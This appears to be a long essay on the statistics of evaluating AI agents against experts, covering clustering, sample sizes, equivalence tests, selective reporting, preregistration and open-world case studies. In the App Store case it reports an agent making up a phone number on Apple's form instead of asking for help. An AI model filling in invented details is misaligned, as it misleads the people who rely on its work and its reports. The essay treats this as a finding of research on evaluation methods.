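For the invented agent, W/B is 1.37 and a case costs 271 times as much as a run, so the best number of runs per case is about 19. A budget of $50,000 would buy ten cases with either one run or 19 runs each, and the standard error would be 12.6 points with one run and 8.5 with 19. If an engineer also had to grade each run for $100, the best number would fall to about seven. It would fall further for a firm that can take its cases cheaply from old job files.

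### Cases that share a project

The calculations so far treat cases as independent, but engineering cases often come in groups. Several may use the same drawings or the same customer's standards, and an agent that misreads a shared document can fail every case that uses it. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same measure to repeated runs, where ρ is the share that comes from differences between tasks.

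*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses a standard formula to convert clustered results into an equivalent number of independent ones. For N cases in groups of average size g, it becomes

effective number of cases = N / [1 + (g − 1)ρ]

In *PLE*, 44 of the tasks share 12 project environments (sets of project files), an average of 3.67 tasks per environment. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 2.67 × 0.3 = 1.8, and the 44 tasks carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. They would count as 44 independent tasks if ρ were 0 and as 12 if it were 1. If the five problems in the invented study all came from one project and ρ were 0.3, they would count as about 2.3 independent cases.

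The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, since Han and colleagues do not report one, and real values vary widely. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program games, has 84 tasks built on 11 shared game files. Across 13 models, the correlation between results on tasks that share a file averaged almost exactly zero, so sharing files lost almost no information. Miller found a large effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Evaluators should therefore record which cases share documents and calculate the correlation from the results.

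This calculation is unreliable with only a handful of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction for clustering still produced intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as stated.

Repeated runs of one case also form a cluster. For the invented agent, ρ is B/(B + W) = 0.0675/0.16, or 0.42. Ten runs on each of five cases therefore count as only about ten independent results, or 50/(1 + 9 × 0.42).

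### How many cases a study needs

To plan a study, evaluators can turn the normal approximation around. For a margin of error d near an expected match rate p, the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

A margin of ±10 points near 80% takes 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 62 cases. Halving the margin to ±5 points quadruples the number to about 246. The approximation is good enough for planning at these sizes, though the final report should still use a Wilson or Bayesian interval. If the observed match rate is 80%, the Wilson interval narrows like this:

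| Matches | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

These figures assume independent cases with one run each. If the cases are clustered, evaluators multiply the number of cases by 1 + (g − 1)ρ. At the rate assumed for the shared environments in *PLE*, 62 cases would become about 112.

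Comparing two agents takes more cases, because both match rates are uncertain. The calculation also depends on power, the probability that the study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, each agent needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Telling a match rate of 80% from one of 60% takes 7.85 × 0.40/0.04, or about 80 cases per agent. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290. With five cases per agent, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would detect the difference between 80% and 60% only about 3% of the time.

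Giving both agents the same cases reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty between cases largely cancel out of the comparison. If the two agents' results on the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and about 40 shared cases give the same precision as 80 separate cases per agent. On average, about nine of those 40 would be cases that only the better agent matches, and one would be a case that only the other matches. The rest, which both agents match or both fail to match, don't help show which agent is better. Evaluators get this benefit only if they analyse the case-by-case differences, rather than comparing the two overall match rates as if they came from separate studies.

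Even with pairing, detecting small differences takes many cases or runs. *OpenGameEval* ran every model 16 times on each of its 84 tasks, and the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was 9.2 points for the median pair of models. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 questions if the paired differences have a variance of 1/9. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed, or the number of runs per task if the set of tasks is fixed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs of each task and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36.

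Adding more cases cannot correct a biased choice of cases or show whether a result depends on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how well rankings of AI models would hold up if the tasks and harnesses changed. The reliability of these rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the benchmarks had tested models in so few harnesses, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised their reliability by at most 0.097. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness were much more reliable, at 0.935 or above. A firm that will use an agent exactly as tested needs only a ranking of these combinations.

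### Showing that an agent equals experts

Suppose the invented study defends its claim of expert-level performance by recruiting engineers. They attempt five comparable cases and match the expert solution in all five, while the agent matched it in four. A significance test finds no significant difference between them, and the study concludes that the agent is as good as the engineers.

The test found no significant difference because the study was too small to detect any but a large one. A 95% interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 62 points worse for the agent to 26 points better. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result is consistent with both equality and a lack of data. If such a result counted as proof of equality, testing an agent on fewer cases would make it easier to show that the agent equals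 experts.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the agent and the engineers differ by an amount that matters. The evaluators choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the agent counts as equivalent only if the data rule out any larger difference in either direction. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. If the evaluators only need to show that the agent is not much worse, they can run a non-inferiority test, which checks only the lower end of the interval.

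Suppose the margin is 10 points, the agent matches in 80% of its cases and the engineers match in 82% of theirs. With 50 cases per group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +11 points. This extends beyond the margin, so the study has not shown equivalence. With 200 cases per group and the same match rates, the interval runs from −8 to +4 points, which is within the margin, so the study has shown equivalence.

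Evaluators would need about 200 cases per group to test non-inferiority with 80% power, and about 275 to test equivalence, if the true match rate is 80% in both groups. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple both numbers. If the agent and the engineers attempted the same cases and their results had a correlation of 0.5, about half as many cases would be enough.

The evaluators have to fix the margin before they see the data, since otherwise they could choose one just wide enough for the agent to pass. The margin should reflect how serious a failure would be. With a margin of ten points, the agent could fail in one more case in ten than the experts. That may be acceptable for early ideas that engineers will check anyway, but it could be far too many failures for a decision that affects safety.

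In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) used a non-inferiority test to compare agents with people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. They gave each agent five runs on each of two programs and scored its understanding out of seven. They compared the agents with the ten highest-rated of 48 human participants on each program, using a non-inferiority margin of one point.

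A group of three agents built on leading proprietary models averaged 5.20 on the first program, compared with 6.70 for the people. The data could not rule out a deficit as large as 2.21 points, so the group failed the test. On the second program, the group averaged 5.07 and the people averaged 5.50. The largest deficit consistent with the data was 0.92 points, so the group narrowly passed. Tested individually, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs.

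Doria and colleagues chose the right kind of test and justified their margin by pointing out that even strong human analysts sometimes miss one of the seven points. But their calculation includes only the variation among runs and among people, so it supports only the claim that three agents came within a point of skilled analysts on these two programs. To extend that claim to reverse engineering in general, they would have to estimate how much the gap between agents and people varies between programs, and two programs are too few for that.

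## Reporting every attempt

Every confidence interval assumes that the evaluators counted all their attempts. If they leave some out, their report can mislead readers about the agent even if every statement in it is true.

Suppose an agent matches the expert in half of all cases, and its developers try ten cases and want to present five successes as examples. They will get at least five successes 62% of the time, so they can usually show five successes and no failures. If they tried only five cases, the agent would match the expert in all of them only 3% of the time. With enough cases, even an agent that matches the expert in one case in five will usually produce five successes.

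| Cases tried | Chance of at least five matches if the true rate is 20% | Chance of at least five matches if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 10 | 3% | 62% |
| 20 | 37% | 99% |
| 40 | 92% | over 99.9% |

A reader who knows how many cases the developers tried can allow for this. Five successes from ten cases mean a match rate of at least 50% on those cases, but five from 40 could mean a rate as low as 12.5%.

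### The best of several runs, prompts or models

Selecting the best of several runs inflates the match rate much as tuning a harness does. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of a match on every run of every case. If the developers run each case three times and count only the best run, the chance of a match rises to 87.5% per case, and the chance of at least four matches in five cases rises from 19% to 88%. They could fairly report the result as "a match in at least one of three runs", but a firm would still have to work out which run to trust.

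Developers can also choose among models and prompts, the written instructions for a model. Testing three models with four prompts, three times each, produces 36 sets of results. Even if every combination has only a 50% chance of matching the expert solution in each case, there is a 68% chance that at least one set will have five matches out of five, assuming the results are independent. With 100 cases per set instead of five, the best set would still match about 61% of the time on average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, therefore calls for an uncertainty measure and the number of runs. Its sample wording gives a mean score of 47.3% alongside a best run of 68.8%.

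Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by having users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

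The private scores were never published, so outsiders cannot tell how much Meta gained. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much chance alone could contribute. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of versions, but they report conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

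The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently. A company has good reason to test several versions and release the best one. The bias comes from reporting the score used to choose that version, and a new round of votes on it would remove the bias.

### Choices made after seeing the results

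Evaluators who report every run can still mislead if they decide how to analyse the results after seeing them. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated this in *False-Positive Psychology* with a real experiment that produced an impossible result. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

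The researchers first described an experiment with 20 students and two songs. In their full account, they described 34 students, a third song and about a dozen questions, any of which they could have used as a result or an adjustment. They had also checked the results after roughly every ten students, without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

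Simmons and colleagues then simulated experiments with no real effect, in which 5% should have given a significant result by chance. The rate rose to 9.5% when researchers could choose between two outcome measures, 7.7% when they could add participants after a non-significant result, 11.7% when they could choose whether to adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. With all four options, they would find a false effect 61% of the time.

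The same thing can happen when evaluators count matches. Suppose again that every run of the agent has a 50% chance of a match.

| What the evaluators allow themselves | Chance of reporting at least four matches in five |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Running six cases and dropping the least favourable one | 34% |
| Also repeating the whole set once and keeping the better result | 57% |
| Also reading the matching rule loosely, which turns one miss in five into a match | 79% |

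Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that even honest researchers who analyse their data only once can bias a result. They write a planned analysis as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for choices such as which observations to exclude. If the choices depend on the data, the analysis becomes T(y; φ(y)). The researcher performs one test, but different data could have led to a different one, and the p-value does not account for that.

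Their examples include two studies of the menstrual cycle published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with the rest of the cycle, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the other days. Both found significant results, and either choice could have seemed the obvious one. Similarly, a reviewer in an agent evaluation might exclude a case because its drawings are confusing. The reviewer might sincerely believe that reason, but might never have noticed the drawings if the agent had matched the expert.

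Researchers have many more such choices in AI experiments because another attempt is so easy to run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency for estimates to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. It covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

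### How much evaluators disclose

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's run. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers cannot check without a record of them.

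Smaller surveys in other fields also found that many results lack a measure of uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 sets of results from studies of AI in hiring gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) found the same omission in 39.1% of 46 papers, and only one of the 46 gave confidence intervals.

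Evaluators also say little about flaws in their tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found no acknowledgement of weaknesses in design or implementation in eight of them. One benchmark included airline requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counted these tasks as passed if the agent left the booking unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Reporting the score of a do-nothing agent would have exposed the problem.

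AI companies publish longer reports when they release a model, but these also have gaps. According to *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), recent reports from leading developers give very little information about whether the developers ran other benchmarks that they left out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. None of the three fully described how the developers had prompted and equipped the model, or stated what result would have changed the developers' conclusion.

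Reed and colleagues also show that a test's answer format can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. The test had required one correct option per question. When the test's makers later required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but not that it might hide a difference between the models.

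### A full record of the invented study

The invented study reports four matches in five cases. The table below compares that report with a full record, which adds other invented details.

| Item | Published account | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Cases considered | Not stated | 12, suggested by engineers |
| Cases dropped before any run | Not stated | 2, because of missing drawings |
| Cases run | 5 | 10 |
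| Cases dropped after a run | Not stated | 5 as "unrepresentative"; the agent had matched 1 |
| Runs | Not stated | 3 per case, 30 in all; the published account uses the best run for each case |
| Earlier prompts and harnesses | Not stated | 2 versions, with 6 further runs on three of the same cases and 1 match |
| Human interventions | Not stated | An engineer restarted the simulator in 2 runs and pointed out the current drawing in 1 |
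| Proposals | 5 per case | 5 per run, 180 in all |
| Compute and cost | Not stated | About 40 minutes of computing and $15 per run, $540 in all |
| Matching rule | "Finds the expert's solution" | Same mechanism; the reviewer settled on this after reading the proposals for two cases |
| Outputs | The four matching proposals | All 180 proposals, with logs |
| Result | 4 of 5 cases (80%) | At least one match in 5 of 10 cases (50%); a match in 11 of 30 runs (37%) |

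Nothing in the published account is false, but including the five dropped cases lowers the match rate from 80% to 50%, and to 37% for a single run. The 95% Wilson interval for the 50% figure is 24% to 76%, and the ten cases are not a random sample.

Human interventions belong in the record because a small hint can replace a large part of the work. The engineer who pointed out which drawing was current may have solved the hardest part of that case. Compute belongs in the record because an agent with more time or tool calls may use a different strategy, so its match rate applies only to the compute budget it was given. The full outputs let other people apply a stricter matching rule or look for matches that the reviewer missed.

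### Plans made in advance

A full record shows what the evaluators did, but readers also need to know which decisions they made before seeing the results. Preregistration means filing a dated plan, usually in a public registry, before collecting any data. For an agent evaluation, the plan would specify the model version, the prompts, the harness, how to draw the cases, the number of runs, the matching rule and the reasons for excluding a run. Reuel and colleagues catalogued 635 benchmarks, and the field for a link to such a plan was empty in every record. The field is part of a new format they created, so some plans may exist that it does not capture.

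Developers could get around preregistration by experimenting first and registering only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore asks how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Developers could still lie, but they would have to write something false rather than just leave something out. In psychology, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, according to research Vaccaro cites. Reduced bias could explain this, but researchers who preregister may also study different questions.

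Many engineers would object that preregistration is too slow and rigid for exploratory work. They learn by watching an agent fail, changing the harness and trying again, so a plan may be useless within two months. Gelman and Loken write that preregistration "hardly seems possible" for most of their own projects, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* similarly warns that choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive.

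The usual reply is to separate exploration from confirmation. A firm with 60 suitable past jobs could let its developers use 20 freely, without a plan, and withhold the other 40. When the developers are satisfied with the agent, they register a plan, run the agent on the 40 withheld jobs and report every result. The plan can allow for foreseeable problems, for example by permitting one restart if the simulator crashes. If something unexpected happens, the developers can depart from the plan and explain why, as Carro and colleagues recommend.

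Gelman and Loken describe a team of psychologists who found a strong link between political attitudes and visual perception. Before publishing, the team repeated the experiment with a fixed plan and a sample large enough, by their estimate, to detect the effect more than 99% of the time. The effect was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.59).

Another objection is that AI experiments are so cheap that anyone who doubts a result can simply rerun them. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easy for researchers to keep trying until they get the result they want. Publishing the code does not solve this, because others can then repeat the final version but still cannot see the abandoned ones. In engineering, the low cost applies only to rerunning an agent on old cases, not to checking it on new ones.

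*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a plan before the release of the model used to test it. A prompt that gives a lucky result on one model often fails on another, and nobody can tune a prompt to a model that does not yet exist. This method suits general claims about what agents can do, but a firm deciding whether to use a particular agent now would do better to test it on new cases.

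Another team can replicate an evaluation by regrading the stored proposals, which tests the grader but not the agent. Rerunning the agent on the same cases shows how much the result depended on luck, but this is possible only if the developer still offers the same model. Testing whether the match rate extends beyond the original cases requires running the agent on a new sample from the same case population.

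### Confidential cases

When a firm cannot publish its engineering cases, outsiders have to take the result on trust, as with Google's unreleased chip blocks. The firm can still withhold the cases and outputs but publish the rest of the record, including how many cases it considered, dropped and ran.

The firm can also commit to a plan without revealing it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The firm publishes the hash before the evaluation and later shows the plan to an auditor, who recomputes the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the plan. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for software of this kind, says that adoption is close to zero. A hash can't prove that the firm made only one plan. The firm could publish ten hashes and later reveal only the plan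 that worked, so the auditor needs to see all ten plans.

A third-party auditor working under a confidentiality agreement can check what the public cannot. The auditor would use the firm's job records to confirm that the list of cases is complete, then draw the sample. The auditor could also check the model provider's bills for signs that the firm made more runs than it reported, and have an independent engineer regrade some of the proposals. If 5 of the invented study's 25 published grades were wrong, rechecking ten at random would find at least one error 94% of the time.

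Accepting such checks has some precedent. When a developer withheld details as sensitive, Reed and colleagues counted a reporting requirement as met if a third party vouched for those details. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends outside audits, because developers have an incentive to disclose selectively.

Even with an audit, a firm could make extra runs through an account that the auditor never sees, and an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The auditor should therefore state who paid for the audit, which records they examined and what the firm withheld. The firm could also publish one representative case, with the names and dimensions changed, so that other engineers can judge how hard the problems were and how much the brief revealed about the solution.

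## What a few closely studied cases can establish

Five cases are too few to estimate a match rate precisely, however fully the evaluators report them. But a few cases can refute a general claim, and reading everything an agent did on a few long jobs can show how it succeeds or fails.

### One success or one failure

*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) defends single cases with the philosopher Karl Popper's example that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. "An agent cannot do this job" is also a general claim, because it covers every run. One genuine success refutes it, even if the agent succeeds in only one run out of 50, as long as nobody did the hard part for the agent.

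A single failure cannot prove that an agent is incapable, since the next run might succeed. It is stronger evidence when a capable agent would have been more likely to succeed under the same conditions. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is capable of a job, and that an incapable agent would always fail. If a capable agent would succeed in 90% of runs, one failure lowers the engineer's estimate to 9%. If the tools are so poor that even a capable agent would succeed in only 20% of runs, the estimate falls only to 44%.

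Evaluators who want to learn from failures should therefore give the agent enough time and money, make sure its tools work, and check which model did the work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened prompts to its Claude Fable 5 model and either refused the flagged ones or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A failed Fable 5 run could therefore be partly due to Opus 4.8.

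### The case for open-world evaluations

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate agents' abilities. A task specified precisely enough for a program to grade is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a high score may not carry over to other work. Benchmarks also leave out many of the difficulties of real jobs, such as vague requests and systems that behave unexpectedly.

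An agent may fail a benchmark task because it can't pass a website's check for human users or because it reaches a limit on the number of requests. Nobody can fix such problems by hand across hundreds of tasks. The budget for each task is also small when there are many. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into computer instructions, and few evaluators could afford hundreds of such experiments.

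Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding "open-world evaluations". These use one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The main evidence comes from reading the agent's logs. A firm that wants to know how often an agent will succeed next month still needs its average performance, which takes a large sample to measure. But a few well-funded attempts can show the best an agent can do, and this is a useful early warning because something that works only under favourable conditions today may soon be common.

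### An app and an invented phone number

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots and Apple's review forms. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source harness OpenClaw, built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

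People intervened five times. Four times, the cause was a software crash or a step that required a person, such as approving the release. The fifth intervention was avoidable and happened because the agent could not find login details it had received earlier. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised these checks without being asked and cut their cost from $35 an hour to $3.

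The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. The researchers had told it they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input, which may have encouraged this. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store screenshots had formatting errors. A benchmark that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have counted the run as a complete success.

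The experiment shows that an agent can get an app through Apple's review with very little help. But Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so it is unclear how the agent would have handled a rejection.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations like this are hard to reproduce and cannot rank agents, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. The internet changes, so the same task may be easier a year later. Experts need a lot of time to judge the work, and logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so even a careful reader may miss something important. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. Counting the crash as a fault in the infrastructure, for example, was a judgment call.

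They make six recommendations:

- state which ability the evaluation tests and what a success would show
- record when, why and how people intervened
- analyse the logs and publish them
- monitor the agent during the run
- rehearse the task first
- report the cost

Anthropic's agent-built compiler passed 99% of a standard set of tests and could compile the Linux kernel, but the code it produced was less efficient than that of an established compiler with its optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts argued that agents had done months of expert work in days, while critics argued that no professional would ship the result. Both views fit the evidence, because the enthusiasts were judging what agents can now build and the critics were judging the quality of the product.

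### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a task with no clear end point. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

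The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The question from the first, on "personas", is whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The second concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and the task is to build a detector that signals when the model becomes less accurate on new data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

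Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw for up to six days, including a 24-hour extension. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate compute budget, and web access. The researchers intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. One author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
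|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviewer of the personas paper thought the agent had hand-picked the traits and that its main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

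The logs contain clues to where the work went wrong. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again. AI reviewers gave both agents many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning their experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

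The agents were much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote code to reproduce their results. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was the bug in the harness.

To check whether the harness or the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent found a real dataset for its tests, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper also lacked a novel contribution.

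### What the forecasters expected

Before the experiments, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would give a paper at least a weak accept, and seven of the twelve expected that any failure would come from a lack of creativity or judgment. The two rejections were therefore not very surprising. The agents' engineering was more surprising, since nine of eleven respondents had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Seven of eleven had also expected selective reporting, but the researchers found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing.

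The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These biases might explain a borderline rejection, but the scores were well below borderline.

It is less clear whether the conditions were favourable enough to make the failures informative. The first two agents did not spend their full budgets, so more money probably would not have helped them. However, the harness bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agents lost some of their working memory with each restart. The agents also had to produce a paper, with no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

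### Good first ideas, rejected papers

The most important result for an evaluation that counts matches is that both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. A grader who saw only those hypotheses and applied a loose matching rule could have recorded a match in both cases, even though both finished papers were clear rejections.

The TabPFN review also suggests that some of the agent's ideas resembled expert ideas that do not work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, wrote that in his own experience the signals the agent tried do fail. An expert who has tried such an idea moves on to another, whereas the agent made the failure the main finding of its paper. A list of untested proposals cannot show this difference.

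The invented study has the same gap, since nobody saw what its agent would do if the first calculation went badly. The shadow evaluations do not prove that the agent would fail, because they cover only two research questions and the reviewers had their own finished work in mind when they judged the resemblance. Engineering also often provides clearer feedback than research, since an agent can use a simulation to check whether a change has helped.

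### A stent with 1,650 adjustable values

A stent is a small tube of metal struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A surgeon inserts it folded around a balloon, then inflates the balloon to expand it. The metal strains most at the bends in its zigzag struts, called crowns. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to reduce this strain in a magnesium stent. The new design had to be about as wide inside after expansion as the original, shorten at most slightly more, and use no more metal.

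The agent could change about 1,650 values in the computer model of the stent. It could run 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. The score was the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns, so only the six most strained crowns could exceed it. The agent lowered this score by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for $19 in model costs. Rebuilding and simulating the same design again usually changed the score by less than 0.004, so the improvement was not noise.

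The task was easier than the 1,650 values suggest. The agent usually gave whole groups of crowns the same shape, so 27 to 40 values were enough to describe most of its designs. But choosing that simpler structure was part of the agent's achievement, because an engineer normally has to choose one before using a conventional optimisation program.

The simulation left out the step in which the stent is squeezed onto the balloon, and it did not model damage to the metal. A colleague therefore ran one of the agent's earlier designs, which had lowered the score by 25%, through a more detailed simulation that the agent had never seen. There, the improvement over the original design shrank to 14%, and the most damaged spot had 63% less damage than the original's. But slightly more of the metal passed the point at which tiny holes begin to join up (8.6% against 7.0%), and squeezing the stent onto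 the balloon took about 16% more force. The agent's best design has not been run through the detailed simulation.

Starostina and colleagues also tested whether the agent was using the simulation results or just its general knowledge. They replayed part of the session and secretly swapped the strains between crowns. Of the agent's 18 predictions about which crowns would be most strained, 14 were among the five worst in the false results, and only one was among the five that were actually worst. Later, when adjusting individual crowns, the agent targeted the truly strained ones only if it had received the real results. There were only two replays of each kind, and one of the agent's main changes did not follow the false results. Even so, this is stronger evidence of how the agent works than its own explanations would be, because the researchers changed one input and observed the effect.

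The same study compared the agent with Tosca, an industrial program for optimising shapes. Starting from the original stent, Tosca lowered the score by 10% and then stopped improving. Starostina and colleagues caution that the problem did not suit Tosca and that an expert might have got a better result with different settings. The agent also depended on people to write the simulation and define which features it could change. The results show that an agent can make a large simulated improvement to a complex part with so few simulations. However, they come from one model and two runs on a research stent, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would improve a commercial product.

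### Two days with robot programmers

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) studied four engineers who program industrial robots at AKE Technologies, a German company. On two days, eight weeks apart, the engineers worked on six kinds of task, including extending a program, finding errors and reversing a robot's path. On the first day, each engineer did half of the tasks with an agent and half without. On the second day, one engineer was absent and the other three switched which tasks they did with the agent.

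They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent, and 14 of 21 without it. The agent helped only with highly repetitive code for movements between many positions, where the results on both days were at least as good as without it.

The observations explain much of the difference. The engineers asked the agent for even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and it often responded by rewriting large sections of code. Its first answers were often a good start, but as the conversations grew longer, it drifted away from correct solutions. It could not see the simulated robot, which the engineers relied on to check movements. On the first day, the engineers almost never used the special instructions the researchers had prepared for common tasks. For the second day, the researchers gave the agent the programming manual automatically, and the share of its solutions that followed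 the company's coding rules rose from 2 in 10 to 5 in 8.

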